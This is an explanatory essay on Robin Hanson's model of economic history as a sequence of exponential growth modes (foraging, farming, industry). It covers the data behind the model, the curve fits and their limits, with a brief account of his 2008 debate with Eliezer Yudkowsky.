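# Growth modes in economic history: did innovation speed up, or did innovations accumulate?

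## What is a growth mode, and what is in dispute?

A growth mode is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly constant percentage rate, and which begins and ends with a shift to a different rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divided the last two million years of human history into three such periods, in which people lived first by foraging, then mostly by farming, then by industry. Hanson estimates that each of these economies grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Almost all the innovations in a history of technology occurred within one of these periods and did not change its basic growth rate. Hanson considers even fire, writing and computers much less important than whatever started farming and industry.

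Growth may have jumped because people became better at finding new methods. Or people may have kept finding them much as before, until they had accumulated enough to make a faster-growing kind of economy possible. Hanson argued about this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, and their argument depends on a few measures that are easy to confuse.

### World product, growth rates and doubling times

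World product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for changing prices. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson listed bananas, submarines and magazine articles among its contents and put the total at about $50 trillion a year. World product equals population multiplied by average output per person, so it can grow because either or both increase.

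The growth rate is the percentage by which world product rises in a year. Over long stretches of history the percentages are tiny and hard to picture, and the doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double, is easier to think with. To get it, divide the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, by the growth rate written as a fraction (1% is 0.01):

doubling time ≈ 0.69 ÷ yearly growth rate

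Hanson's estimated doubling times correspond to growth rates of 0.08% a year for the farming era, 1.2% for the changeover to industry and 4.6% for the twentieth century.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | about 870 years | 4% |
| 1.2% | about 58 years | 82% |
| 4.6% | about 15 years | more than ninefold |

At the lowest of these rates nobody would notice growth in a lifetime. A bad harvest would hide fifty years of it.

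The formula also gives the growth rate from a doubling time. David Roodman reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019. Dividing 0.69 by 19 years gives a growth rate of a little over 3.6% a year.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the economy gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If two economies of size 1 both need a century for their first doubling, the exponential one needs another century to reach size 4, while the hyperbolic one gets there sooner.

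| Doubling | Exponential: years taken | Exponential: total years | Hyperbolic: years taken | Hyperbolic: total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 to 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 4 to 8 | 100 | 300 | 25 | 175 |
| 8 to 16 | 100 | 400 | 12.5 | 187.5 |

After one doubling, the two economies look identical. After four, the hyperbolic economy is more than two centuries ahead. Its next doubling takes 6.25 years and the one after that about three. All the remaining doublings fit into the 12.5 years before year 200, when the curve reaches infinity.

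Roodman writes both kinds of growth as one equation, in which *y* is the size of the economy and *s* and *B* are constants:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

If *B* is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on the economy's size, and growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth is hyperbolic. The table's second economy has a *B* of 1, so doubling its size doubles its growth rate. That value keeps the arithmetic easy but is somewhat high. In the model of world growth in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a doubling in size multiplies the amount added each year by 2 to the power of 1.5 to 1.75, or about 2.8 to 3.4. The same doubling would multiply it by two in the exponential economy and by four in the table's hyperbolic one.

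The equation also makes an assumption about how people affect one another. Two islands with no contact, each growing at 1% a year, still grow at 1% when counted as a single economy, because exponential growth does not require them to interact. Hyperbolic growth does, and joining the islands must raise the growth rate of both. The usual explanation is that people copy each other's discoveries, so a bigger population has more discoverers and each discovery reaches more users.

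Heinz von Foerster and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, made the most notorious use of this reasoning in *Science* in 1960. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population began to fall behind the curve only around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Because no real quantity can become infinite, a hyperbolic curve can at best describe growth over a period that some limit eventually ends.

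In a chain of growth modes, growth is exponential for a very long time, then shifts within a comparatively short time to a much higher rate, and is exponential again. Over a long enough period, this looks like a hyperbola because the doublings come closer together in both. But unlike in a hyperbola, the growth rate does not rise between shifts.

### Why population stands in for output before 1800

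Nobody recorded the output of the world economy in 3000 BC, so estimates for the distant past start from the number of people. The theory of the Malthusian economy, named after Thomas Malthus, justifies this substitution. In such an economy, extra output feeds extra people, and income per person stays near subsistence.

In *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), the economic historian Gregory Clark builds the theory from three assumptions: custom fixes a society's birth rate, the death rate falls when living standards rise, and living standards fall when population rises. The third assumption follows from the limited amount of land. Each additional worker on a fifty-acre farm adds to the harvest, but by less than the one before.

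Clark writes that technological advance before industry "produced people, not wealth". If someone invents a better plough, harvests improve and everyone eats better for a while. Fewer people die, births outnumber deaths, and the population grows. Each person then has less land, so income per person falls until deaths once more match births. The society ends up with the better plough, more people and the same standard of living as before.

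Subsistence here means the income at which a population just replaces itself. People at that income need not be hungry. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, yet a farm labourer's daily wage bought eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650. Two pounds a day would have kept a labourer fit for work. The theory rules out a lasting upward trend in income, and it allows only very slow population growth. By Clark's figures, the world's population grew from perhaps 100,000 in 100,000 BC to 770 million in 1800 with an average of 2.005 surviving children per woman.

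If income per person has no trend, world product and population grow at the same percentage rate, so a series for one can be used for the other. Hanson therefore measures world product in units of one person living at subsistence. The English wage figures give a rough idea of how large the resulting error can be. Halving income per person changes output by as much as one doubling. An error of that size is tolerable across the seven doublings that Hanson counts in the farming era, but it would far exceed the growth of any single century at 0.08% a year.

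Population can't be used as a substitute for output after about 1800, when output began to grow faster than population. Living standards in the richest countries are now ten to twenty times the world average of 1800, and population figures don't capture any of that gain. For the last two centuries, the series therefore has to use estimates of output itself.

### Three meanings of "rate of innovation"

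In a Malthusian economy, a growing population is evidence that people were finding better methods. Faster growth does not by itself show that they were getting better at finding them. "The rate of innovation" can mean the number of innovations the whole economy makes in a year, the number per person, or the number of useful finds from a given amount of searching.

Suppose a valley holds 1,000 farmers. Each tries one new thing a year, such as sowing a week earlier or crossing two kinds of bean, and one trial in 200 is worth keeping. The valley gains five useful methods a year. Over the generations these methods add up, until the same land feeds 10,000 farmers. Each farmer still makes one trial a year and one trial in 200 still succeeds, but because there are ten times as many farmers, the valley now gains fifty methods a year.

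The valley's total rate of innovation has risen tenfold, but the rate per person and the quality of the search have not changed. The original 1,000 farmers could have reached the same total if each had found time for ten trials a year, or if they had learned which kinds of change were worth trying, so that one trial in twenty succeeded.

| | Farmers | Trials per farmer per year | Trials that succeed | Methods found per year | Methods per farmer |
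|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 200 | 5 | 0.005 |
| More people | 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 200 | 50 | 0.005 |
| More effort each | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 200 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Better search | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 20 | 50 | 0.05 |

If each method adds 0.1% to the valley's productive capacity, that capacity grows by about 0.5% a year at the start and by about 5% a year in each of the other rows. Someone who knew only the growth rate could not tell those other rows apart.

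The example optimistically assumes that no two farmers discover the same method and that good ideas never run short. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson describes two opposing effects on growth. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy lets its members explore more ideas, which speeds it up. So ten times as many people won't necessarily produce ten times as much innovation, and people can search for ideas as well as ever yet find less each year.

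### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the exchange of 2008

Hanson teaches at George Mason University and had been working on growth modes for ten years when the argument began. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson presented his growth modes and what they might imply about the future in June 2008. On 23 June Yudkowsky posted a different reading of the history of life and intelligence, and Hanson replied the same day.

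Hanson and Yudkowsky took the subject up again in November, in a much longer series of posts that they later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The main question by then was whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. They discussed economic history because Yudkowsky wanted to find out whether they disagreed about the past before they argued about the future, and because Hanson thought that any theory of the future should fit the recorded growth curves. Hanson had told Yudkowsky this at a conference in Oxford, and Yudkowsky admitted he was surprised, because it had never occurred to him that his ideas should yield numbers.

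Hanson studied history using concepts that economists had long applied to growth, and counted people and output. Yudkowsky thought in terms of optimization, his word for any process that searches many possibilities and reliably finds rare good ones, as natural selection and human thought both do. He separated the resources available to such a search, such as the number of people, from how efficiently it uses them. This is close to the difference between "more people" and "better search" in the valley example.

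Hanson and Yudkowsky both accept that growth jumped. Hanson thinks the jumps happened when ordinary innovations had accumulated until the economy was large, dense or knowledgeable enough to grow in a faster way. Yudkowsky thinks the deepest breaks in history came when the search for innovations itself changed, and that population and output curves are a poor guide to when that happened.

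## How did Hanson find three growth modes in two million years of history?

Hanson's growth modes come from a single working paper, which he revised at least five times. He announced the idea in a short message to a mailing list, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, in June 1998. The paper's first version dates from that September, and he was still revising the paper in December 2000.

Many authors had already divided history into foraging, farming and industry, and economists routinely used exponential growth to describe one period or the change from one to the next. Hanson knew of nobody who had fitted the whole sequence of growth periods to data. A few had come close by drawing curves on graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes and time counted backwards from the present. On such a graph, the same distance covers fewer years closer to the present, so steady exponential growth looks like a burst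 followed by a plateau. Hanson thinks many of these authors mistook the plateau for a real pause. Roodman notes in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that Hanson was also the first to study output instead of population over so long a span.

### Fifty-four estimates of world product

Most of the series comes from the economist J. Bradford DeLong's *Estimating World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998). DeLong combined estimates of world population and income per person. He inferred income for early dates from population growth, and for the years since 1800 he added an admittedly arbitrary factor of four to allow for better products.

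Hanson kept DeLong's figures from 10,000 BC onwards. The three older figures traced back to speculations published in 1960, and Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates. One, based on genetic evidence, put the population at about ten thousand people in two million BC, and the other put it at about half a million in 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 points, all but two of them from the last 12,000 years. Hanson's estimate of growth in the foraging era, which covers more than 99% of the period, therefore depends on those two points and the series' value when farming begins.

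A constant doubling time fits these few points well. A population of 10,000 that doubles every 224,000 years, the figure in Hanson's preferred fit, grows to about 480,000 by 750,000 BC and 4.7 million by 10,000 BC. But growth could have stopped and started many times between these points, and the series would not show it.

Hanson fitted curves by least squares on logarithms. For each date, he took the difference between the logarithm of the estimate and the logarithm of the curve's value, squared it, and added up the squares. The best curve has the smallest total. Using logarithms makes a curve that is 10% too high count the same in 5000 BC as in 1990. Without them, the economy has grown so much that a 10% miss in 1990 would outweigh everything before industry, and the fit would describe only the twentieth century.

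### A sum of four exponentials

Hanson's first model adds several exponential terms together. Each term has a starting size and a doubling time, so four terms give eight numbers to adjust. A fast-growing term can start as a negligible part of the total, but it eventually overtakes the slower ones, and the whole economy then grows at that term's rate.

With four terms, Hanson got an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola. Most of the remaining error came from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. With three terms, the fit was visibly much worse.

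| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (Hanson's "hunters") | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270 times | 7.5 |
| No name | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | more than 6.3 |

The last column compares world product at the end of each mode's period with what the earlier terms alone would have produced by then. Farming's 7.5 doublings mean the world economy was about 180 times as large as foraging alone would have made it.

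We can take the model fairly literally for farming. The foraging and farming terms are equal in 4700 BC, at about four million people each. Going back from there, the farming term halves every 860 years, to about 57,000 people in 10,000 BC. Hanson finds this plausible because populations living on domesticated plants and animals seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years while most people still foraged.

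Further back, the model becomes implausible, because its farming term shrinks to one person around 23,600 BC and to a fraction of a person before that. As Roodman notes, the formula implies that the growth processes behind every later revolution were already present in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but were too small to notice. Hanson's own explanation relies on a threshold of size, density or knowledge. The formula has no such threshold, so it describes the timing of the shifts without explaining it.

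Foraging, farming and industry are recognisable ways of life, but the 58-year term, which dominated from 1730 to 1903, matches no obvious fourth one. Hanson concluded that the term appeared only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a sum of those two terms would allow. So he looked for a formula in which the speed of a shift could vary.

### A formula for sharp and gradual shifts

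The formula he chose is a CES combination, where CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. Economists mostly use it to describe how two inputs, such as labour and machinery, combine to produce output. Hanson used it to combine an old part of the economy, *x*, with a new part, *y*:

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

If the power *a* is 1, the formula gives the plain sum *x* + *y*. As *a* rises, *C* gets closer to whichever part is larger, and the switch from one to the other becomes more abrupt, while it becomes more gradual as *a* falls towards zero. A third part can be included by applying the formula twice, first to foraging and farming, then to that result and industry.

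The reason *a* controls the speed of the switch becomes clear from the growth rate of *C*. Suppose the old part grows at a rate *g* and the new part at a faster rate *h*. The growth rate of any quantity is the rate at which its natural logarithm rises, and here the logarithm is

ln *C* = (1/*a*) × ln(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)

Raising a quantity to the power *a* multiplies its growth rate by *a*, so *x*^*a* grows at *ag* and *y*^*a* at *ah*. Differentiating with respect to time gives

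growth rate of *C* = (1/*a*) × (*ag* × *x*^*a* + *ah* × *y*^*a*) ÷ (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)

The *a*'s outside and inside cancel. What is left is a weighted average of the two growth rates:

growth rate of *C* = (1 − *w*) × *g* + *w* × *h*, where *w* = *y*^*a* ÷ (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)

The weight *w* on the new mode starts near 0 and ends near 1. If *T* is the year in which the two parts are equal, then *y*/*x* in any other year *t* is e^((*h* − *g*)(*t* − *T*)), and substituting this gives

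*w* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*h* − *g*)(*t* − *T*)))

This is a logistic curve, the S-shape familiar from the spread of epidemics and new products. It rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and passes through one half in year *T*. When *w* is 10%, the ratio of the new mode's weight to the old mode's is 1 to 9. When *w* is 90%, the ratio is 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. The ratio grows at the rate *a*(*h* − *g*), so

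years from 10% to 90% = ln 81 ÷ (*a*(*h* − *g*)) ≈ 4.39 ÷ (*a*(*h* − *g*))

Halving *a* therefore doubles the length of the shift. As *a* approaches zero, the weight settles at one half, so the two growth rates are averaged. In the May 2000 version, Hanson mistakenly writes that they add up when *a* is zero.

The same arithmetic explains the 58-year term. In a plain sum, where *a* is 1, a shift straight from an 860-year doubling time to a 15-year one would go from 10% to 90% complete in 97 years. World product in Hanson's series accelerated over several centuries, which is too long for a single step to match. Two smaller steps, centred on 1730 and 1903, can approximate it.

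### Three modes, with a long shift to industry

With the CES formula, Hanson needed only three exponential terms. This model also has eight adjustable numbers (three sizes, three doubling times and two powers), so the two models are equally flexible. The average error fell slightly, to 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of world product | CES power |
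|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The abstract of December 2000 describes the same pair of models. Hanson adds that each mode multiplied world product by a few hundred, which agrees with the 8.9, 7.6 and 9.2 doublings in this table (factors of about 480, 190 and 590). The main change from May is that he now infers a doubling time of days instead of weeks for a possible next mode, though the record only "weakly suggests" it.

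The two powers give shifts of very different lengths. For farming, the new growth rate is about 0.076 percentage points a year higher than the old one. Multiplying that difference by the power, 2.4, and dividing 4.39 by the result gives a shift of about 2,400 years, from roughly 6060 BC to 3650 BC. For industry, the difference is 10.9 percentage points a year and the power is 0.094, so the shift takes about 430 years, from around 1806 to 2234.

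Hanson calls the shift to farming sharp and the shift to industry smooth, although the shift to farming takes more than five times as long. He is comparing the length of each shift with the doubling time of the economy it leads to. Output in the farming mode doubles every 909 years, so the shift to farming lasts less than three doublings. Output in the industry mode doubles every 6.3 years, so the shift to industry lasts almost seventy. If the modes were simply added together, the shift to farming would take about 5,800 years and the shift to industry only 40.

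The formula gives a growth rate for any year during the shift to industry:

| Year | Weight on industry | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.5% | 0.13% | 540 years |
| 1700 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 147 years |
| 1800 | 9.5% | 1.1% | 63 years |
| 1900 | 23% | 2.5% | 27 years |
| 2000 | 45% | 5.0% | 14 years |
| 2100 | 69% | 7.7% | 9 years |

In the CES model, the growth rate rises throughout the past five centuries, and the industrial economy has not yet reached steady exponential growth.

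### Why industry "starts" in 2020

The model has industry starting to dominate in 2020, which sounds like a mistake. The programmer Hal Finney thought so when he read a draft that put the date at 2019. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Finney (2000) asked whether farming could really still produce more than industry when farmers were only a tiny percentage of the American population.

In Hanson's model, 2020 is the midpoint of the shift from the farming mode to the industry mode, when both have equal weight in the growth rate. Hanson accepts that much of the modern economy outside farming would then count as part of the "old" mode, and he takes this as a reason not to read the names "farming" and "industry" literally.

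The formula gives a stronger reason. At the midpoint *x* equals *y*, so *C* is (2*x*^*a*)^(1/*a*), or 2^(1/*a*) times either part. In a plain sum, where *a* is 1, that multiple is 2, as expected for two equal halves. When *a* is 0.094, it is about 1,600. Each "part" of the world economy in 2020 is therefore about 1/1,600 of the whole, which no division of factories and farms into two groups could produce. In 1700 the industrial part is less than a quadrillionth of the farming part, and less than a millionth of one person's subsistence, yet including it raises world product in that year by almost half. The industrial part is a mathematical device for bending the curve, and its size has no meaning, although its growth rate and timing do.

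The same device produces the 6.3-year doubling time, which Finney also doubted. He thought 15 or 58 years more reasonable, and pointed out that the Dow Jones share index had taken 15 to 20 years to double for most of the century. Hanson answers that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years because it was still in the middle of a long shift. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), he wrote that the world is "slowly approaching" a doubling time of about six years.

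So far it has not come closer. The formula implies growth of more than 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, enough to multiply world product by about 2.7, but in Roodman's figures it only doubled. DeLong's allowance for better products may explain some of the gap, but not all of it, since a factor of four spread over two centuries adds only 0.7% a year.

This affects the paper's best-known claim, that each mode grew over a hundred times faster than the last. For industry, the claim holds only with the 6.3-year doubling time, which makes industry 144 times faster than farming but implies a growth rate that the world economy has never had. With the 15-year doubling time that Hanson took from the twentieth century, industry is about sixty times faster than farming, which is still an enormous jump.

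### Substitutes and complements

Hanson also interprets the two powers economically. He says a power above 1 means the modes substitute for each other, and a power below 1 means they complement each other. Foraging and farming were substitutes because they competed for the same land and labour. A field planted with wheat, for example, could no longer be used for hunting. Farming and industry were complements because better farming freed workers for industry, and farms often adopted industry's methods.

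If, at the midpoint, foraging alone could support five million people and farming alone another five million, then with a power of 2.4 the two together support about 6.7 million, because they interfere with each other. With a power of 0.094, the combination is worth 1,600 times either part.

Economists would not normally use the formula with a power of 2.4. In the standard version, set out in the Minneapolis Fed's *The CES Production Functions*, the power is at most 1, which means that the inputs are perfect substitutes. The standard version also weights the inputs by shares that add up to 1. Hanson leaves out these shares, so his total can be 1,600 times as large as either of two equal parts. Economists usually draw the line between substitutes and complements at a power of 0, so 0.094 would normally count as mild substitution.

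The data measure how gradual each shift was. Cooperation between farming and industry could make a shift gradual, but a simpler explanation is that countries industrialised at different times. Britain did so long before China, and a world total that combines early and late countries will accelerate slowly even if each country changes quickly. The fit can't separate these explanations.

Hanson looked for further clues to what the new mode was. If it began as a fast-growing part of a slow-growing economy, something should have been growing at the new rate before the total did. He found a candidate in the work of the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of engineers in the United States doubled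 every 10.

Hanson inferred from this, "though only weakly", that the industrial mode might be a new way of spreading knowledge, through a network of specialists who write to one another, whereas earlier societies had passed seeds and tools from neighbour to neighbour. The match is loose. Price's quantities grew at several different rates, and with enough rates to choose from, one was likely to fall between 6 and 15 years. The idea is still interesting because it treats industry as a change in how innovations spread, which is closer to Yudkowsky's thinking than most of Hanson's later arguments are.

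### How much the results depend on the data and the formula

Hanson prefers the CES model, but the 54 points offer little support for it over the four-term sum. Its total squared error is only 8.5% smaller. The sum did better when Hanson refitted both models using only the data up to 1900 and compared their predictions for the next hundred years with what happened.

| | Growth of world product, 1900 to 2000 |
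|---|---|
| Four-term sum, fitted to 1900 | 35 times |
| Three-term CES, fitted to 1900 | 22 times |
| Hanson's series | 37 times |

The sum came remarkably close. The CES model fell short mainly because, without the twentieth-century data, it put the midpoint of the shift to industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, from 6.4 years to 6.3. Hanson concluded that estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of dates. That is fair, but the stable estimate could still be wrong, because both fits assume that growth approaches a fixed rate along a logistic curve, and in neither had the curve reached that rate.

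The number of modes is less certain. Finney read a draft that still included the old figures for the distant past, and his message records its results. With those figures, Hanson needed five terms in the sum and four in the CES combination.

| CES doubling times | March 2000, older prehistoric figures | May 2000, newer prehistoric figures |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mode | 1,367,000 years | none |
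| Foraging | 130,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 908 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

The abstract of that draft, which Hanson posted as *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), refers to "at least three" modes. Three weeks later he had adopted the newer population estimates, replacing three ancient data points with two. This removed the extra mode and slowed the estimated growth of foraging by two fifths. The estimates for farming and industry did not change, because almost all the data lie in the last 12,000 years. The evidence for a long, slow farming era followed by much faster growth is therefore far stronger than the evidence that foragers grew at one constant rate for two million years.

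### Animal brains as an earlier mode

Hanson added a row for the growth of animal brains at the top of both tables. He reasoned that an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain, so brain growth was the relevant process before people began to spread.

The numbers come from Dale Russell, a palaeontologist at the National Museums of Canada who helped work out how to judge the intelligence of extinct animals from fossils. According to NAAPO, a group of radio astronomers, the method rests on the idea that an animal of a given size needs a certain amount of brain just to run its body and can use the rest for thinking.

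By Russell's estimates, the mass of the largest animal had doubled every 70 million years or so since animals became common in the fossil record, about 550 million years ago. Brain size relative to body size had doubled about every 50 million years. Relative size here means brain volume divided by body volume to the power of two thirds, so total brain size is relative size multiplied by body size to that power, and the growth rates combine as

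1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34

Maximum brain size therefore doubled about every 34 million years, or some 16 times in all.

Foraging, with its doubling time of 224,000 years, grew about 150 times faster than animal brains had. Hanson expresses speed-ups as powers of two, and in the CES model the exponents are 7.3 for foraging, 7.9 for farming and 7.2 for industry. Three such similar numbers suggest a pattern much more strongly than two would. Hanson qualified the claim in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), his announcement of the April revision, where he wrote that each mode had grown over a hundred times faster than its predecessor "if we count" the growth of animal brains.

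There are good reasons not to count it. Hanson himself says that brain size does not translate directly into world product. His calculation also multiplies growth in the largest body size by growth in the largest relative brain size, as if the same animals had both, but the largest dinosaurs had very small brains.

Even the steady trend is doubtful. Clemson University describes a study led by the evolutionary biologist Jeroen Smaers that found no predictable path in the relative brain size of mammals. Much of the variation among living mammals goes back to changes that followed catastrophes, and great apes, elephants and dolphins evolved their extreme proportions only after a change of climate 23 to 33 million years ago. The study doesn't directly refute the 34-million-year average, because it covers only mammals, while Russell's figures are for the record-holders among all animals. But an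 average over 550 million years can include long pauses and sudden jumps, which a growth mode is supposed to lack.

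## How reliable are the figures for ancient population and output?

Hanson's curves can't be more reliable than the 54 estimates they are based on, and those estimates are not all independent. Most of the farming-era estimates come from a single atlas published in 1978. The output figures before 1820 are the same population figures, slightly adjusted.

### Where the population figures come from

DeLong took his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer, who used Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* for the figures back to 10,000 BC. DeLong took his income figures since 1820 from Angus Maddison, an economic historian who reconstructed the output of past economies.

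In his 1998 paper, DeLong compared Kremer's series with several others and found that nearly all of them were close. He warned that this did not mean they were correct, "just that they are the same". Some of the agreement comes from borrowing. According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a set of research notes for the book *What We Owe the Future*, Maddison filled gaps in his data with McEvedy and Jones's figures and drew heavily on them for everything before 1500.

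DeLong found one large disagreement among the population estimates. For 5000 BC, Blaxter gives a figure about eight times everyone else's. The date matters because Hanson's shift to farming is centred on 4856 BC. In the series Hanson used, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 5 million in 5000 BC and 170 million in AD 1. The doubling time is therefore about 15,500 years before 5000 BC and just under 1,000 years after it. With 40 million people in 5000 BC, it would be 1,500 years before that date and 2,400 years after, so growth would have sped up thousands of years earlier and then slowed down. Blaxter is probably wrong, because no one else gives a figure that high, but the midpoint that Hanson's model gives to the year depends on a handful of estimates like this one.

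### How DeLong worked out ancient incomes

DeLong inferred early incomes from population growth by way of a modern pattern. Between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher, and each extra percentage point of growth per year went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. DeLong assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times and ran it backwards. For the period before industry, his method amounts to roughly this:

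income per person ≈ $340 + $1,165 × population growth in percent per year

The $340 is the income in his table for periods when population hardly grew, so it serves as the subsistence level. Between 5000 BC and 1345, population grew by an average of 0.07% a year, and the formula gives an income of about $420. The world average in 2000 was about $6,100.

Since population never grew by more than a small fraction of a percent per year for long, the inferred income per person barely changes. In DeLong's preferred series, world product rose 474-fold between 10,000 BC and 1800, while population rose 225-fold and income per person only 2.1-fold. DeLong calculated even that 2.1-fold rise from population, so the output figures for those twelve thousand years add almost no information to the population figures. An error in population also affects output twice. If McEvedy and Jones overestimated the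 population in 1700, DeLong's total is too high both because it includes too many people and because the faster growth leading up to 1700 implies a higher income per person.

In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), an expanded reprint for the think tank Equitable Growth, DeLong wrote that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air". But he had a reasonable argument for his estimates. A preindustrial population with plenty of food roughly doubles every generation, as European settlers in the Americas did, which is growth of about 2.5% a year. The actual rate was 0.07%, so most people must have been living close to subsistence.

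Skeletons provide a separate check on income. DeLong cites evidence that men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches both just before farming and today. Heights show no consistent trend between the start of farming and the start of industry, which supports the assumption that income was flat. They also suggest that foragers ate better than the farmers who replaced them. If a forager's income was twice a farmer's, the farming era's 7.6 doublings of output in Hanson's preferred model would fall to 6.6.

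DeLong also published a version closer to Maddison's method, in which income stays constant before 1500. Before 1800, the two versions never differ by more than about 29%, or less than half a doubling. This suggests that the choice between these methods matters little for that period, but it doesn't test the population figures, which both versions share.

Later work has not replaced these estimates. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy*, wrote that the most comprehensive evidence for the centuries before 1820 is for population, and he looked for clues to income in measures such as the share of people living in towns. His successors maintain the Maddison Project Database, in which some countries' estimates now reach back to AD 1, but its regional estimates begin only in 1820, according to Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)*. Our World in Data's long series for the whole world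 uses World Bank figures from 1990 onward, the Maddison Project's growth rates for 1820 to 1990, and Maddison's older database for the years before 1820.

Some historians doubt that it makes sense to estimate ancient output at all. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a blog post about DeLong's estimates, objects that people in the ancient world exchanged only a tiny fraction of goods and services for money. This objection matters less for Hanson than for DeLong, because Hanson's "world product" is close to a head count for most of history.

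### The allowance for new goods

For the last two centuries, the difficulty is deciding what counts as growth. Maddison valued past output at recent prices, which ignores that people in 1800 could not buy a refrigerator or an antibiotic at any price. DeLong estimated that about three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He arrived at his factor of four by using the result, found in some economic models, that real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of goods available. He also published a series without this allowance, which he called "ex-Nordhaus" after William Nordhaus, the economist who had persuaded him to make it.

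Hanson states that he used DeLong's preferred series, and his figures match it. World product grew 37-fold in the twentieth century both in Hanson's data and in the series with the allowance, but only half as much in the series without it.

| | With new goods (used by Hanson) | Without new goods |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1800 to 2000 | 234 times | 59 times |
| Growth, 1900 to 2000 | 37 times | 19 times |
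| Doubling time, 1950 to 2000 | 15 years | 18 years |

Two of the nearly eight doublings since 1800 therefore come from the multiplier alone. Some allowance for new goods is surely right, since few people would accept a modern income if they could spend it only on goods from before 1800. But DeLong made no similar allowance for iron tools, glass, paper or other inventions of the farming era. The adjustment raises the measured growth rate for industry but not for farming, which exaggerates the contrast between them. AI Impacts used the series without the multiplier. On those figures, the late twentieth-century economy grew about fifty times faster than Hanson's farming mode, compared with sixty times on Hanson's own figures.

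### Three points for two million years

The foraging era has far less data, with only three population estimates. Hanson's two replacement estimates, both from a paper by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues, are 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. McEvedy and Jones's estimate for the eve of farming, in 10,000 BC, is 4 million.

Between the first two figures, population grew 50-fold, which is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or one every 221,000 years. Between the last two, it grew eightfold, which is three doublings in 740,000 years, or one every 247,000 years. The whole case for steady growth among foragers rests on the similarity of these two rates.

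Much of the closeness is due to luck. The anthropologist Kenneth Weiss's figure of half a million applies to the whole period between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BC. Hanson placed it in the middle of that period, but either end would have been as defensible.

| Date given to the half million | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 177,000 years | 330,000 years |
| 750,000 BC (Hanson) | 221,000 years | 247,000 years |
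| 500,000 BC | 266,000 years | 163,000 years |

With the early date, growth among foragers slowed by almost half. With the late date, it sped up by more than half.

The estimates also measure different things. Weiss multiplied the area that people inhabited by a population density typical of recent foragers, so his figure is a guess at the total number of people alive. The figure of 10,000 comes from genetics and is an effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised, freely mixing population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one did. Effective size can be far below the actual number of people, especially if local groups often died out and people from elsewhere resettled their land. Stone tools can also come from people who have no living descendants and so left no trace in today's genes.

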